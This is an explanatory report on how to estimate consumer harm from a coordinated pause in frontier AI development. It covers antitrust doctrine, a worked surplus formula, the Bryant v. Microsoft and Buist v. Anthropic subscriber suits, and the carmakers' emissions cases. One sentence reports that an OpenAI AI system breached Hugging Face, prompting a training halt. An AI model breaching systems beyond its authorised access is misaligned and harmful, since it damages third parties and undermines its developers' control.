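# Estimating consumer harm from a coordinated frontier AI pause

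## What a pause is and what counts as harm to consumers

A coordinated pause is an agreement among the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop or slow the creation of more capable models. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Supporters want a pause so that safety research and regulation can catch up with the technology. Agreements among rivals to hold back their products are suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, because customers usually end up paying more or getting less. Anyone who brings an antitrust case against a pause therefore faces the question of how much worse off customers are than they would have been without it.

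The idea of a pause has moved from open letters into company policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as the legal researcher Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). By September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, was arguing for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, which led Karpf to ask in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all.

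### What the developers would hold back

Developers build a frontier model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then test the model before selling access to it. An agreement to pause could cover either training or release. If developers start no new training runs, they can still release models they have already trained, so customers notice nothing at first and miss out on new models only later. If developers hold back releases, customers lose the next model immediately, but work inside the companies continues, and the model eventually released may be better than the one customers missed. An agreement to slow the pace is harder to see from outside because new models keep arriving, but with smaller improvements or longer waits between them.

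*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from Anthropic's in-house institute, describes a demanding version of a pause. According to the essay, a meaningful pause requires several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped. The agreement must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Checking is the difficult part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead.

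Nobody has settled how long a pause should last. The 2023 letter called for six months, while Amodei spoke of gaining "an extra year or two", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). The length matters to any estimate because harm accumulates month by month.

### From separate decisions to a binding agreement

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) analyzes as an antitrust problem. The scheme starts with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Investigators then study the capability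 and put safeguards in place, and work resumes only once safety thresholds are met. This pause is narrower than the general stop in Anthropic's essay, and its harm to consumers would depend heavily on how many models count as "similar".

Alaga and Schuett offer the scheme in four versions, and the legal risk changes with each:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Every developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. Antitrust law has little to catch here, because the offence requires an agreement.
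- **A pausing agreement.** The developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, notify one another of failures and stop work when a model fails. Felstead sees considerable risk in this.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model, or anyone else's, fails. The rivals sign nothing with each other, but one firm's failed test still cuts another firm's output.
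- **A pausing requirement.** A law or regulation orders the stop, and a developer that obeys it does not break antitrust law.

Real commitments do not always fit neatly into these categories. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without that rival's consent, and at that point there may be an agreement. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold would also prove to a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

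Whether developers would have paused separately affects the estimate of harm as well as liability. OpenAI, for example, halted its own model training after its AI system breached the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a developer would have stopped anyway, its customers lose nothing more when it also agrees to stop. But the usual argument for coordination is that developers will not stop alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, say the industry relies on collaboration because of the competition to build more powerful models, a White House that wants to stay ahead of China, and the prospect of record stock market listings. A developer that has publicly said no lab can reasonably pause alone will find it awkward to argue in court that every lab would have done so.

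### Section 1 and its two rules

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts have long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) summarizes how courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal without proof of their effects because they nearly always reduce competition and output. Examples include fixing prices and dividing up customers. Agreements to limit output ordinarily fall under the rule too, and a pause looks a lot like one. However, courts have declined to apply the rule where they had little experience with the type of arrangement, or where the product could not exist without some cooperation, as with sports teams that must agree on the rules of the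 game. A pause is unfamiliar, but the argument that the product requires cooperation seems weaker because the labs have sold models for years without such an agreement.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market, meaning the area in which products effectively compete. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must show that the restraint has some benefit for competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would reasonably achieve the same benefit. Against a pause, a plaintiff might argue at this stage that shared safety testing would have achieved the same benefit without anyone stopping work.

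A plaintiff can prove the initial harm directly or indirectly. Direct proof is evidence of lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect proof is evidence of market power, plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Market power is the ability to profitably raise prices, or lower quality or output, for a sustained period. For a pause, direct proof would be evidence of improvements that customers did not get, and indirect proof would depend on whether they could have gotten those improvements elsewhere. Both kinds of proof normally require the plaintiff to define the market, which could be chatbots or, less conventionally, AI research itself. However, the U.S. Supreme Court has observed that it did not need a precisely defined market in some earlier cases about agreements between direct competitors, and a pause is such an agreement.

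The American Express case also shows that raw trends can mislead. The company barred merchants from steering customers toward other cards, and the government argued that the ban had pushed up merchants' fees. American Express had raised its cut of each purchase by an average of 0.09 percentage points between 2005 and 2010. But card transactions grew by 30% from 2008 to 2013, and Visa's and Mastercard's fees rose even at merchants that did not take American Express, where the ban did not apply. The Court held that rising fees were just as consistent with growing demand. Use of AI would very likely keep growing during a pause, so neither side could prove much with before-and-after figures alone.

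Safety enters the antitrust analysis, if at all, as the developers' justification for the pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead doubts that a court would be much more receptive to the claim that competition in AI is too dangerous, though he allows that it might treat catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction differently. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one unnamed antitrust expert thinks the rule of reason can already handle legitimate safety cooperation, while another objects that weighing safety against lost competition is beyond the agencies' expertise and arguably contrary to *Engineers*.

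An estimate of consumer harm should keep public safety benefits separate. A lower risk of catastrophe may be worth far more than what subscribers lose, but it does not change that loss. However, if subscribers would value a model that makes fewer harmful mistakes, that improvement is part of the product's quality and belongs in the estimate.

### Who has to put a number on the harm

Under the per se rule, a plaintiff can show that an agreement is illegal without proving its effects. Whether the plaintiff needs a figure for the harm depends on the remedy sought.

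The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can all sue to end a pause. They don't need a damages figure to seek an injunction, a court order against the conduct. Under the rule of reason they would still have to prove a substantial effect on competition, and an estimate of its size would help, though a rough one might be enough. A state attorney general who seeks money for the state's residents, however, has to put forward an amount.

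Private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, but they must prove that the violation injured them and by how much. This applies even under the per se rule, though courts accept a reasonable estimate of the amount. The loss must also be antitrust injury, meaning harm that the antitrust laws exist to prevent and that results from what makes the conduct unlawful. A shareholder's loss when a stock falls on news of a pause is not antitrust injury. Private plaintiffs can also seek an injunction based on a threatened loss. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 want both remedies, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

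Treble damages would probably apply to a pause. A federal statute on joint research limits plaintiffs to their actual damages in some cases, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

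### Harm as a gap between two worlds

The harm is the difference between what happened to customers and what would have happened to them in the but-for world, the estimated course of events without the agreement. Customers may have paid more, received a worse product, or had fewer products to choose from. For subscribers to a monthly service, a simple formula covers all of this:

H = Σ Nₜ × [(Pₜ − P′ₜ) + (V′ₜ − Vₜ)]

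Here t is the month, N is the number of subscribers, P is the monthly price, and V is the most that a typical subscriber would pay for a month of the service. The prime marks denote the but-for world, and Σ means adding up every month in which the two worlds differ. The first difference, the price paid minus the but-for price, is the overcharge. The second is the dollar value of the quality that subscribers missed. Choice affects V because people who cannot get the product that suits them best settle for one they value less. V minus P is consumer surplus, so H is the surplus that subscribers lost.

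Either difference can be negative. Developers with nothing new to sell might compete harder on price, and the saving would offset some of the missing quality. The formula also leaves out people who would have subscribed to a better or cheaper service and did not. An economist would add their lost surplus to the total, but these people paid nothing and would struggle to claim damages.

The usual measure of damages for buyers is the overcharge, but list prices might not change during a pause. One solution is to use a quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed level of performance, which falls when a product improves at an unchanged list price. If competition would have made today's performance cheaper, subscribers who keep paying the old price have been overcharged, even though their bills are the same. This reasoning is fairly standard in economics, but it is less certain that a court would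 accept it for a chatbot subscription.

### The example pause

In a hypothetical example with invented round numbers, four leading US developers agree not to train or release a more capable model for six months, but keep selling their existing ones. Their combined ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, for a total of $200 million a month, or $1.2 billion over the six months.

The $1.2 billion is what subscribers spend during the pause, not the harm itself. The harm could exceed it, because people may value a service at much more than they pay for it. Each dollar of harm per subscriber per month adds up to $60 million over six months, or $180 million after trebling.

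Now suppose that without the agreement a better model would have come out three months into the period, still at $20, and that the typical subscriber would have valued it at $2 a month more than the old one. The pause delays it by six months. Subscribers' bills don't change, but they miss $20 million of value a month for six months, or $120 million in total. Half of that loss falls after the pause ends, because the model arrives at the start of the tenth month instead of the fourth. If the developers used the time to prepare and the delay was only four months, the loss would be $80 million. If the model would have failed its safety tests and gone unreleased for those months anyway, the loss would be zero.

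## Two lawsuits by chatbot subscribers: Bryant v. Microsoft and Buist v. Anthropic

Subscribers to AI chatbots have brought two antitrust suits in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Bryant v. Microsoft*, which began in October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers claimed that Microsoft had restricted OpenAI's supply of computing power, so that subscribers paid too much for a worse product. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, which began in September 2026, subscribers to four chatbots claimed that the developers had agreed to improve them more slowly. Only *Buist* concerns a slowdown, but the *Bryant* plaintiffs had several years of price data, and their case has already produced a ruling. The monthly price of ChatGPT hardly changed, however, which was a problem for the *Bryant* plaintiffs, and the *Buist* plaintiffs are likely to face a similar one.

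### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computing supply

OpenAI needs computing power to answer every ChatGPT question, and early in its history it agreed to get that power only from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) by the subscribers' law firm, Bathaee Dunne, Microsoft used this exclusivity clause to hold OpenAI back while preparing its own chatbot, Copilot. Demand for ChatGPT grew faster than the supply of computing. The subscribers say that as a result they paid too much and put up with slow responses, less choice and a wait for features that OpenAI lacked the computing power to release.

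The arrangement's existence was hardly in doubt. The complaint calls the agreement "secretive", but it also quotes Microsoft's 2024 annual report, in which the company describes itself as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It was harder to determine how the arrangement affected people paying for ChatGPT.

The eleven people who sued had each paid $19.99 or $20 a month. Three had cancelled but said they would be interested in subscribing again if the restriction ended. This helps the request for an injunction, because a former customer who will never come back has no future loss for a court to prevent.

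The subscribers alleged harm in what they called the Consumer Generative AI Market, a US market that they said began when OpenAI launched its paid service, ChatGPT Plus, in February 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft compete in it, as has the Chinese developer DeepSeek since early 2025. OpenAI offers a limited version of ChatGPT for free and charges a flat monthly fee for the newest models and better access. It also charges software developers to use the underlying models, priced by the token, a small unit of text. The subscribers treated all of this as one business, which was convenient because they had paid by the month but their best price evidence was by the token.

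Bathaee Dunne repeatedly called Microsoft OpenAI's "horizontal competitor", meaning a rival at the same level of the supply chain. The wording matters because the agreement was also a contract between a supplier and its customer, and courts usually judge exclusive supply contracts under the rule of reason but are less forgiving of deals between rivals. If four chatbot developers agreed with each other to slow down, their status as competitors would not be in dispute.

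### What token prices can tell a subscriber

The price evidence came from two episodes in 2025. First, DeepSeek's arrival set off a price war, but OpenAI's tokens still cost 136 to 200 times as much as competitors'. Then, in June, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing from Google as well, and OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by as much as 80%. OpenAI also launched new image features and more powerful models. Bathaee Dunne called this "a powerful natural experiment" and argued that, because prices fell and quality rose when the restriction loosened, the restriction must have caused the earlier high prices and lower quality.

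That conclusion needs more support. Token prices also fall because chips get cheaper, developers run models more efficiently, and competitors cut their prices. DeepSeek had entered the market only months before. A better test would compare OpenAI with developers that could always choose their computing supplier. If their prices fell by about as much in the same months, the end of exclusivity explains little of OpenAI's price drop. The Supreme Court relied on a similar comparison in the American Express case.

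The two price figures are also hard to reconcile. If they concern the same model and competitors' prices didn't change, a price 136 to 200 times the competition's would still be 27 to 40 times the competition's after an 80% cut. Something other than Microsoft's restriction would have to account for the remaining gap, most obviously a difference in model quality, which price per token doesn't measure.

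The subscription price is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. One of them joined in February 2023 and was still paying $20 a month when the complaint was filed in October 2025, four months after Microsoft eased the restriction. Others who left in 2024 had also been paying $20. If the restriction had inflated the fee, one might expect the fee to have fallen when the restriction eased. The subscribers therefore have to argue that the change was in quality, and that they paid the normal price for a product worth less than it should have been. Measuring this quality-adjusted overcharge requires putting a dollar value on faster responses and better models.

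How much this matters is easy to see with a rough calculation. The subscribers claimed an overcharge from November 30, 2022, to February 1, 2025, although OpenAI had no subscription to sell for the first two months or so. A person who subscribed for the remaining 24 months paid $480. There are at least three ways to get from the 80% figure to that person's loss:

- If the whole reduction would have carried over to subscriptions, the but-for price was $4 a month and the overcharge was $384, or $1,152 after trebling.
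- If computing accounted for a quarter of the fee and nothing else would have changed, the but-for price was $16 and the overcharge was $96.
- If OpenAI would have kept the price at $20 and offered a better service, the loss is whatever the improvement was worth to the subscriber, and the 80% figure does not help to find it.

The third possibility looks the most realistic, given what OpenAI did after June 2025. It is also the one that most resembles a pause.

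The claimed period also ends oddly early, in February 2025, although the restriction lasted until June and the subscribers say that OpenAI's prices stayed inflated during the price war. One of the eleven plaintiffs did not subscribe until April. For the time after the claimed period, the subscribers mainly allege a threat that Microsoft could tighten the supply again.

### The court dismisses the antitrust claim

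Microsoft responded with two motions in December 2025. It called the case "devoid of fact and economic sense", according to Riley (2025), *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*, and accused the subscribers of trying to dodge an arbitration clause in ChatGPT's terms of use. Arbitration would have moved the dispute from court to a private decision-maker. The subscribers answered in January that Microsoft had no right to insist on arbitration, according to Law360's case page, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*.

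At a hearing before Judge P. Casey Pitts in April 2026, Microsoft called the alleged injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Both are real weaknesses in the estimate of harm. The injury is indirect because Microsoft sold computing to OpenAI, which then sold subscriptions to the plaintiffs. It is speculative because extra computing would have helped subscribers only if OpenAI had used it for them, and OpenAI could have used it to train new models or serve business customers instead. Federal courts generally allow only direct buyers to recover antitrust damages, partly to avoid tracing losses through steps like these. The subscribers could respond that OpenAI was a party to the unlawful agreement and that they bought directly from it. But they sued only Microsoft and portrayed OpenAI largely as Microsoft's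 victim.

The injury is speculative because it is hard to know what would have happened without the alleged conduct. A court would have to estimate how much more computing power OpenAI would have bought, from whom and at what price, and then what it would have charged for ChatGPT.

Later that month, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which allowed OpenAI to seek deals with rival cloud providers such as Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). This did not resolve the subscribers' fear that Microsoft would again restrict OpenAI's computing supply, because a right to sell models is different from a right to supply computing. But it did make drastic remedies harder to justify. Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025) reported that the subscribers had asked for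 treble damages and an injunction that could include "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business.

In September 2026 the judge refused to send the case to arbitration and dismissed the antitrust claim, but not the whole suit, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The outcome alone does not show that the judge accepted Microsoft's view of the injury as indirect and speculative. Nor does it settle whether Microsoft raised ChatGPT's price. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so nobody had yet had to defend the natural experiment against other developers' prices.

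### A proposal, three replies and a lawsuit

Buist followed an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on September 12, 2026, calling on the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and strengthening safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On September 14, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four subscribers sued all four companies on September 18, in case number 3:26-cv-10693.

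The plaintiffs treat this sequence as an ordinary contract, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan points out, the complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Its only factual sources are executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

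Public statements are good evidence that the leaders favoured a slower pace, but weaker evidence of what anyone agreed to do. Fortune quotes Altman on "consistent safety requirements" and starting "the work of providing this confidence". OpenAI could say that this meant shared safety standards, which might not delay any model. Lehane's confirmation is ambiguous in the same way, because companies can work together for weeks on testing methods without agreeing on a release date. Estimating harm requires knowing which models the companies agreed to delay and for how long. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two comes closest to specifying a length, but he offered it as a goal.

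The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers to those services. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The class excludes users of the free versions, although they would also have to wait for better models.

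The class differs from the relevant market. The four defendants would probably look powerful in a market limited to paid subscriptions to general-purpose chatbots. A broader market would also include free chatbots and other developers' models, including the Chinese models that the Bryant plaintiffs count in their market. The Buist plaintiffs may hope to avoid much of this argument by relying on the per se rule, but they would still have to prove their own losses.

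### Paying the same for a product that improves less

The plaintiffs in Buist say that an agreement by the main rivals to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" reduces the value of a paid subscription. In the formula for lost surplus, the price is the same with or without the agreement, and the whole loss comes from quality, V′ minus V.

An antitrust claim concerns what competition would have delivered, whether or not the companies promised it. The companies could not answer such a claim by saying that they never promised any particular improvement, though that would be a good defence to a claim for breach of contract. It would also not be enough to show that the chatbots kept getting better after September 2026, because a subscriber could have a better product than last year and still have a worse one than competition would have produced.

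The value of the missing improvement would vary a lot between subscribers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write complex software might pay another $50 a month for a stronger model, while someone who uses it for recipes might not notice the difference. The average subscriber can show a loss even when many subscribers lost nothing, which causes trouble in a class action, as it did in the litigation over the heartburn drug Nexium.

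A more immediate problem is that the lawsuit came only six days after Amodei's essay. Because training takes so long, an agreement made on September 12 to start no new training runs could not have harmed subscribers by September 18. An agreement to hold back releases could have, but only if a developer had a finished model that it would otherwise have released that week.

The loss from the example pause could be small. If ten million subscribers each missed a model worth an extra $2 a month to them, six days without it cost them 40 cents each, or $4 million in total. Lehane's statement might extend the period. If the "several weeks" of work began in mid-August and included an agreement from the start to hold back a finished model, the loss would be about $20 million by the time of the lawsuit. If the same model arrived one or two years late, the loss would be $240 million or $480 million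 before trebling. Almost all of the harm that would make the case worth bringing was still in the future when the plaintiffs filed it.

Subscribers could argue that they lost something at once, but the claim would be hard to win. Suppose a customer paid $200 on September 1 for a full year, expecting the service to improve during that time. News of a slowdown immediately makes the remaining months less valuable, much as bad news lowers the price of a share. This makes economic sense, but a court would have to price improvements that nobody had announced, and the loss would disappear if the new models arrived on time. Customers who pay monthly have an even weaker claim because they can cancel.

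Under the Clayton Act, which lets private parties bring antitrust suits, a serious threat of loss can support an injunction, but damages are available only for an injury that has already happened. The Buist plaintiffs were therefore better placed at the start to ask a court to stop the agreement than to ask for money. Plaintiffs who file early can still try to recover damages by adding later losses as the case proceeds. Any such claim here will depend more on what the four companies released after September 2026 than on what their leaders said in the first week.

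An injunction would also benefit subscribers only to the extent that the companies started racing again, which a court would have to assume. The court could forbid the companies to coordinate the pace of development, but it would be very unlikely to order any of them to train or release a model, and each could still decide to slow down on its own.

The case was apparently still at an early stage in December 2026, with no reported ruling on whether the plaintiffs' theory is legally sufficient.

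### Would the problems in Bryant recur?

The directness problem mostly goes away in Buist because each plaintiff pays one of the companies accused of making the agreement. There is no supplier in between, and no need to guess how a victimised developer would have used extra computing. If the developers agreed to delay better models, their own subscribers are the most obvious people to have gone without them.

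Speculation is a bigger problem in Buist than in Bryant. The Bryant plaintiffs had a contract that both sides acknowledged, a date when it loosened, and prices from before and after that date, though they drew too much from those prices. The Buist plaintiffs sued before there was any data from after the agreement. They would need to estimate a normal pace of improvement for each company and then show that the agreement, and nothing else, explains any shortfall. Progress can slow without an agreement because training runs fail, chips arrive late or safety tests turn up problems. A company may also stop for its own reasons, as OpenAI did when it halted training after the Hugging Face breach.

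Arbitration could also become an issue in Buist. In Bryant, the judge refused to let Microsoft rely on an arbitration clause in another company's terms of use. But OpenAI is itself a defendant in Buist and could try to rely on its own clause against ChatGPT subscribers, whom the Bryant ruling would not necessarily protect. Individual arbitration would be a serious obstacle because few people will hire an economist to recover a few dollars.

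Even plaintiffs who get past these early stages can fail on the evidence. In September 2025 another judge of the same court, James Donato, ruled for Meta before trial in a monopoly case brought by Facebook users. He found "too great an analytical gap" between the facts and the opinion of the users' expert, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). The legal claim was different from the one in Buist, but any expert who tries to value a chatbot improvement that never arrived would also need data connecting a plausible story about competition to the amount claimed.

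### The request for an antitrust exemption

Amodei raised the antitrust problem himself. He wrote in his essay that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between the labs "or at least" enabled them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Buist plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. They object to companies going ahead while the request was still pending, but not to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. This concession is sensible, because US antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even for something that would hurt their customers.

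The companies may want more now than they did when the essay was written. The broad exemption Law360 reported goes much further than a waiver for conversations. With a narrow waiver, labs could compare test results or warn each other about dangerous behaviour, and their customers might lose nothing. An exemption for the slowdown itself would cover the conduct that delays new models.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune, and asked why the industry's leaders would want them. With its "moat-digging"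 remark, the administration more specifically accused the leading companies of wanting protection from competitors.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also calls such agreements self-serving, but while the administration objects to slowing AI down, he objects to who would be in charge of the slowdown. He warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful for-profit companies control safety through private deals. Stan notes that the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Rowley's position is coherent, but it is slightly at odds with a claim that his clients' main loss is a chatbot that improves too slowly.

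Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, though the two requests can go together. A company that sincerely wanted regulation might also want legal cover until it arrived, particularly while the president opposes it. The charge that the companies want to protect their lead from competitors is harder to assess. A slowdown would spare the leaders some of the cost of racing one another, but it would also work against that goal by giving companies outside the agreement time to catch up. The charge makes more sense if the companies could get the government to hold back everyone else too.

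Motive can help an estimate of harm in one respect. If internal documents showed that the companies expected to save money or keep prices up by slowing down together, that would be evidence that competition had been giving customers something the companies would rather not provide. The documents would not show how much it was worth to customers, because a developer could save a billion dollars by cancelling a training run that subscribers would barely have valued, or save very little by delaying a model they badly wanted. An exemption would affect subscribers' ability to recover their loss but not its size.

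## Carmakers that agreed not to compete on emissions technology

Two government cases about car exhaust most closely resemble the claim in *Buist* that rivals agreed to improve a product more slowly. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of jointly holding back devices that reduce smog. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that three German groups had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Neither government had to estimate how much the agreement harmed consumers. In the American litigation, states, cities, farmers and a maker of smog devices also claimed losses, but the courts rejected their claims before anyone measured the harm.

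### The American carmakers' joint programme

By the early 1950s scientists had identified cars as a major cause of smog, and the American carmakers responded with a joint research programme. On July 1, 1955, they signed a cross-licence that let each company use the others' patents on pollution devices and required all of them to share technical data. They also agreed not to publish results or offer a finished device to the public unless every company consented, according to the federal district court in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (C.D. Cal. 1973). The court saw nothing unlawful in the cross-licence itself, and sharing patents can speed up research, but letting any company veto a release takes away much of the reward for developing a device first.

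In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, under Section 1. Fifteen states described the alleged conspiracy in detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said the carmakers appraised outside inventors' patents jointly and insisted that an inventor who licensed one of them give the rest equally good terms. A carmaker that found a better device therefore could not use it to get ahead. The states also alleged that the companies would install devices only on a date they had all agreed on.

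The main example was a device that feeds unburned gases from the engine's crankcase back into the cylinders instead of letting them escape. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos*. The states alleged that in 1961 the carmakers agreed not to install it outside California until the 1963 models, although it was ready for the 1962 models and at least some of the companies were willing to install it then. In late 1962 the carmakers allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that California's pollution board intended to make mandatory.

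Even for such a simple device, the length of the delay depends on what would have happened otherwise. Time reported that the carmakers chose the 1963 date after Abraham Ribicoff, the federal health secretary, threatened to seek a law unless they fitted the device to their 1964 models. That date was a year before his deadline but a year after the one in the government's lawsuit. Private plaintiffs later argued that the device could have gone into the 1960 models, which would make the delay three model years. Cars sold in California had it from the 1961 model year, so the carmakers knew how to make it, but that does not show that any of them would have fitted it elsewhere while its rivals did not.

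The evidence is better for exhaust controls, because companies outside the agreement were also developing them. California was going to require these controls on new cars once its pollution board had certified two devices. In June 1964 the board certified four, none of them from the carmakers, according to a federal appeals court decision, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (9th Cir. 1979). Eight weeks later all four carmakers announced that they would install their own systems in their 1966 models. The Justice Department said that executives had called this "technologically impossible" and changed course only because outsiders had developed similar devices. If AI developers abandoned a pause within weeks of an outsider releasing a better model, that would similarly suggest that they had been holding something back.

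A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. In October 1969 the carmakers accepted a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, without admitting liability, so the government never had to prove its case. States, cities and other claimants tried to join the case to block the settlement or add an admission that would help them win treble damages, but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California turned them away in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Private plaintiffs can use a judgment that the government wins at trial as initial proof of a violation, but they cannot use a consent decree that way.

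The Justice Department had asked for an injunction and no money, so the decree only had to list what the carmakers must stop doing. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982) reports that the decree originally barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from taking joint positions before regulators. Thirteen years later, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a looser version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It let the carmakers do joint research but still barred them from agreeing to delay installing emissions technology or to restrict one another's choice of installation date. It also required them to license their patents from the 1955 pool free of charge to anyone who asked. The modified decree expired after five years.

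### Who could claim a loss from smog

Twenty-two states, along with counties, cities and individuals, brought their own suits. They said cars would have polluted less without the conspiracy, and they wanted compensation for damaged public property and the cost of dealing with smog. A proposed class of more than 115,000 farmers sought compensation for lower crop yields. These losses came from breathing, farming in or cleaning up dirty air, and did not depend on whether the claimants had bought a car.

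Harm from smog was hard to prove for a whole group at once because smog affects each resident differently. In 1970 the trial court refused to let anyone sue on behalf of all US citizens or all residents of an area (Fowler, *Sherman Act*, 1971). In a price-fixing case, buyers can prove their losses largely with the same evidence, because every purchase at the inflated price is an injury. Chatbot subscribers fall between smog victims and these buyers, since they all paid a known price but did not all lose the same amount.

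Most of the damages claims ended with the Ninth Circuit's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution M.D.L. No. 31* (1973). The Clayton Act gives damages to people injured in their "business or property", which the court took to mean commercial interests. The governments had not claimed any commercial loss. The farmers had, but they also needed to show that the loss occurred in the part of the economy where the carmakers had restricted competition, which was the development and sale of pollution-control devices. The farmers had no business there, and the court said they "were not even on the firing range". An inventor or manufacturer of smog devices would have qualified.

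The commercial-interest requirement would not stop chatbot subscribers from claiming damages today, because the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay are injured in their property. Courts still ask how closely a loss is connected to the restricted market, which would probably rule out much of the harm that people attribute to slower AI progress. A patient who might have been helped by a drug discovered with a better model is in much the same position as the farmers. The patient's loss could be larger than anything subscribers suffer, but it would not count towards damages.

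The states and cities could still seek an injunction, and they asked for an unusual one that would make the carmakers install modern pollution devices, free or at a reduced charge, on cars already on the road, and reimburse owners who had paid to have them installed. Washington and the other states had also asked for an accelerated research programme that would deliver effective devices by the date they would have existed without the conspiracy. This would have restored the but-for world directly, instead of paying people for the difference. The states thought it was the only adequate remedy because nobody could accurately measure the harm in money.

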